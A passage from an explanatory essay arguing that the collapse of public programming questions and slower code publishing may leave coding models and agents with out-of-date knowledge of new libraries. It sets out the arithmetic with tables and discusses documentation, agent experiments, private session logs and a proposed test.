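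Most importantly, the test set stays the same from one model to the next. This makes it suitable for comparing models over time, but it can't show whether they are up to date. A model could predict those files perfectly even if its training data included nothing about software released since OpenAI chose them.

### A smaller flow and a gap in recent knowledge

A fall in publishing can have little effect on the total stock of public code but greatly reduce what models learn about recent developments. Suppose the stock is 100 units and people add 8 a year.

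| After five years | Total stock | Compared with no change | Written in those five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| People still add 8 a year | 140 | – | 40 |
| They add 4 a year | 120 | 14% smaller | 20 |
| They add nothing | 100 | 29% smaller | 0 |

If the flow of new code halves, a developer has 14 per cent less to train on, which repetition or better filtering could easily make up. But there is only half as much code covering whatever changed in those five years, and repeating older code doesn't fill that gap.

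Halving the amount of public writing can remove less than half of the knowledge it contains, because people often write the same thing many times. If public posts about a new library are scattered at random across facts, with an average of *m* posts per fact, the chance that at least one post covers a given fact is 1 − *e*^(−*m*).

| Average posts per fact | Facts covered | If posts halve | If posts fall by 99% |
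|---|---|---|---|
| 4 (a popular library) | 98% | 86% | 4% |
| 1 | 63% | 39% | 1% |
| 0.2 (an obscure one) | 18% | 10% | 0.2% |

Losing half the posts about a popular library does little harm because many of them repeat the same facts, but losing half the posts about an obscure one removes nearly half of what anyone could have learned about it. Questions on Stack Overflow have fallen by about 99 per cent since ChatGPT appeared, which leaves almost nothing about either kind of library unless people are posting the same facts elsewhere. Public code has grown, so working examples of a popular new library should be plentiful even if agents wrote most of them, but the record of what went wrong is missing.

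Rare programming languages have the same problem even when they are not new. The Stack v2 covers 619 languages, so most of them can make up only a small share of its tokens. In the months after ChatGPT's release, Stack Overflow posts about rare languages tended to fall less than posts about common ones, so programmers were still asking each other about the languages ChatGPT handled worst. Stack Overflow probably no longer provides much new material on these languages, because the whole site now receives about 1,000 questions a month across all languages.

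### Unfamiliar tasks and new tools

A model's training data ends on a certain date, but an agent can use tools to look things up and run programs. Tests without these tools show how much of recent progress depends on them. Epoch AI found that progress sped up on three of four measures of AI capability at about the time reasoning models appeared. The fourth, an index built from WeirdML V2, kept rising at a steady rate. WeirdML V2 is a programming test in which models get five attempts to submit working code and cannot use external tools.

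Epoch AI suggests that reinforcement learning has not concentrated on working under such restrictions. WeirdML V2 does not test new libraries, so it cannot measure how out of date a model's knowledge is. But its results are a reason not to assume that faster progress on familiar kinds of work carries over to everything else. On Epoch AI's general index, the best models have gained about 14 points a year since September 2024, compared with 6 for models without reasoning.

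Documentation is the most direct remedy for out-of-date knowledge. An agent can open the manual for the version of a library installed on the user's machine and copy the relevant pages into the model's context, so the model doesn't need to have seen them in training. Someone proposed a version of Tailwind's documentation for this purpose. In Raschka's account, pretraining gives a model its knowledge, later training lets it access that knowledge, and the software around the model lets it apply what it knows. Supplying documentation at the time of use adds knowledge at the last stage.

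It only works if the agent opens it. A model that has seen ten thousand examples of an old function may write the old call without checking. If the new version has removed the function, the program stops with an error, and the agent can correct itself. If the function still exists but now measures time in milliseconds instead of seconds, the program runs and gives wrong results. Public warnings from other programmers used to be most useful for errors like this.

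Models can also avoid new tools altogether. When Koren's team asked seven models to build 100 websites, almost every model used Tailwind for almost every site. Tailwind may have been a sensible choice each time, and the experiment didn't measure whether a newer framework would have been better. But such uniform choices can slow the adoption of a better new tool. Suppose half of programmers would pick a new library over an old one, but agents always pick the old one. If agents make the choice in 70 per cent of projects, the new library ends up in 15 per cent of projects instead of 50. The next model is then trained on fewer than a third as many examples of the new library, and is less likely to recommend it.

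The makers of a new library can work against this with good documentation and ready-made instructions for agents, and users can name the library they want. Neither helps a programmer who doesn't know the library exists. She might once have learned of it from an argument in the comments under an answer.

### What could replace public questions

Documentation can replace only some public questions. It can describe what inputs a function takes and what it returns, but it seldom covers conflicts between two libraries or a feature that fails on one kind of computer, because the people who wrote it didn't know about them. Programmers found such problems by accident and reported them. Agents can write documentation by reading the code, but the code shows only what a program does. A maintainer would have to explain why it works that way and which parts are about to change.

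An agent can discover some of the missing facts by experiment. If two libraries conflict, it can install both, watch the program fail and try other versions until it works. Villalobos and colleagues listed similar ways around a shortage of human text. They suggested that models might learn from users' messages or the results of their own experiments, and thought this would probably become necessary for AI to go beyond what people know.

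Such trials have two drawbacks compared with a public answer. First, what the agent learns is usually lost when the session ends, so the agents of a thousand users with the same conflict each repeat the same experiment. Stack Overflow's site for agents is an attempt to let them share their results. Second, some failures are hard to reproduce. A program may break only after running for three weeks, or only with a million users. An agent with an hour and an empty test machine will not find such failures, which people discover by running the software for years.

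The companies that run the agents see many of these failures in their users' sessions. These private logs may be a better source than Stack Overflow was, because they include people who would never have posted a question, but they can replace it only for the company that owns them. Villalobos and colleagues doubted that developers could make full use of private messages and social media posts, partly for privacy reasons and partly because competing companies hold the data. The same problems apply to coding sessions. Each company learns only from its own customers, so a fix that appears often in one company's logs may be missing from another's. University researchers have no access to any of these logs.

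A fair test of whether public questions still matter would use libraries released after a model's training data ends. Researchers could give the same agent the same tasks with no outside help, then with documentation, then with documentation and the ability to run its code, and finally with public discussion of the library as well. The tasks would have to include problems that users met after months of use, since an agent could solve most beginners' exercises from the manual. If adding public discussion made no difference, the loss of public questions would matter mainly to the people who used to read them. If it helped a lot, the developers with the best private logs would have an advantage that old public code could not offset.
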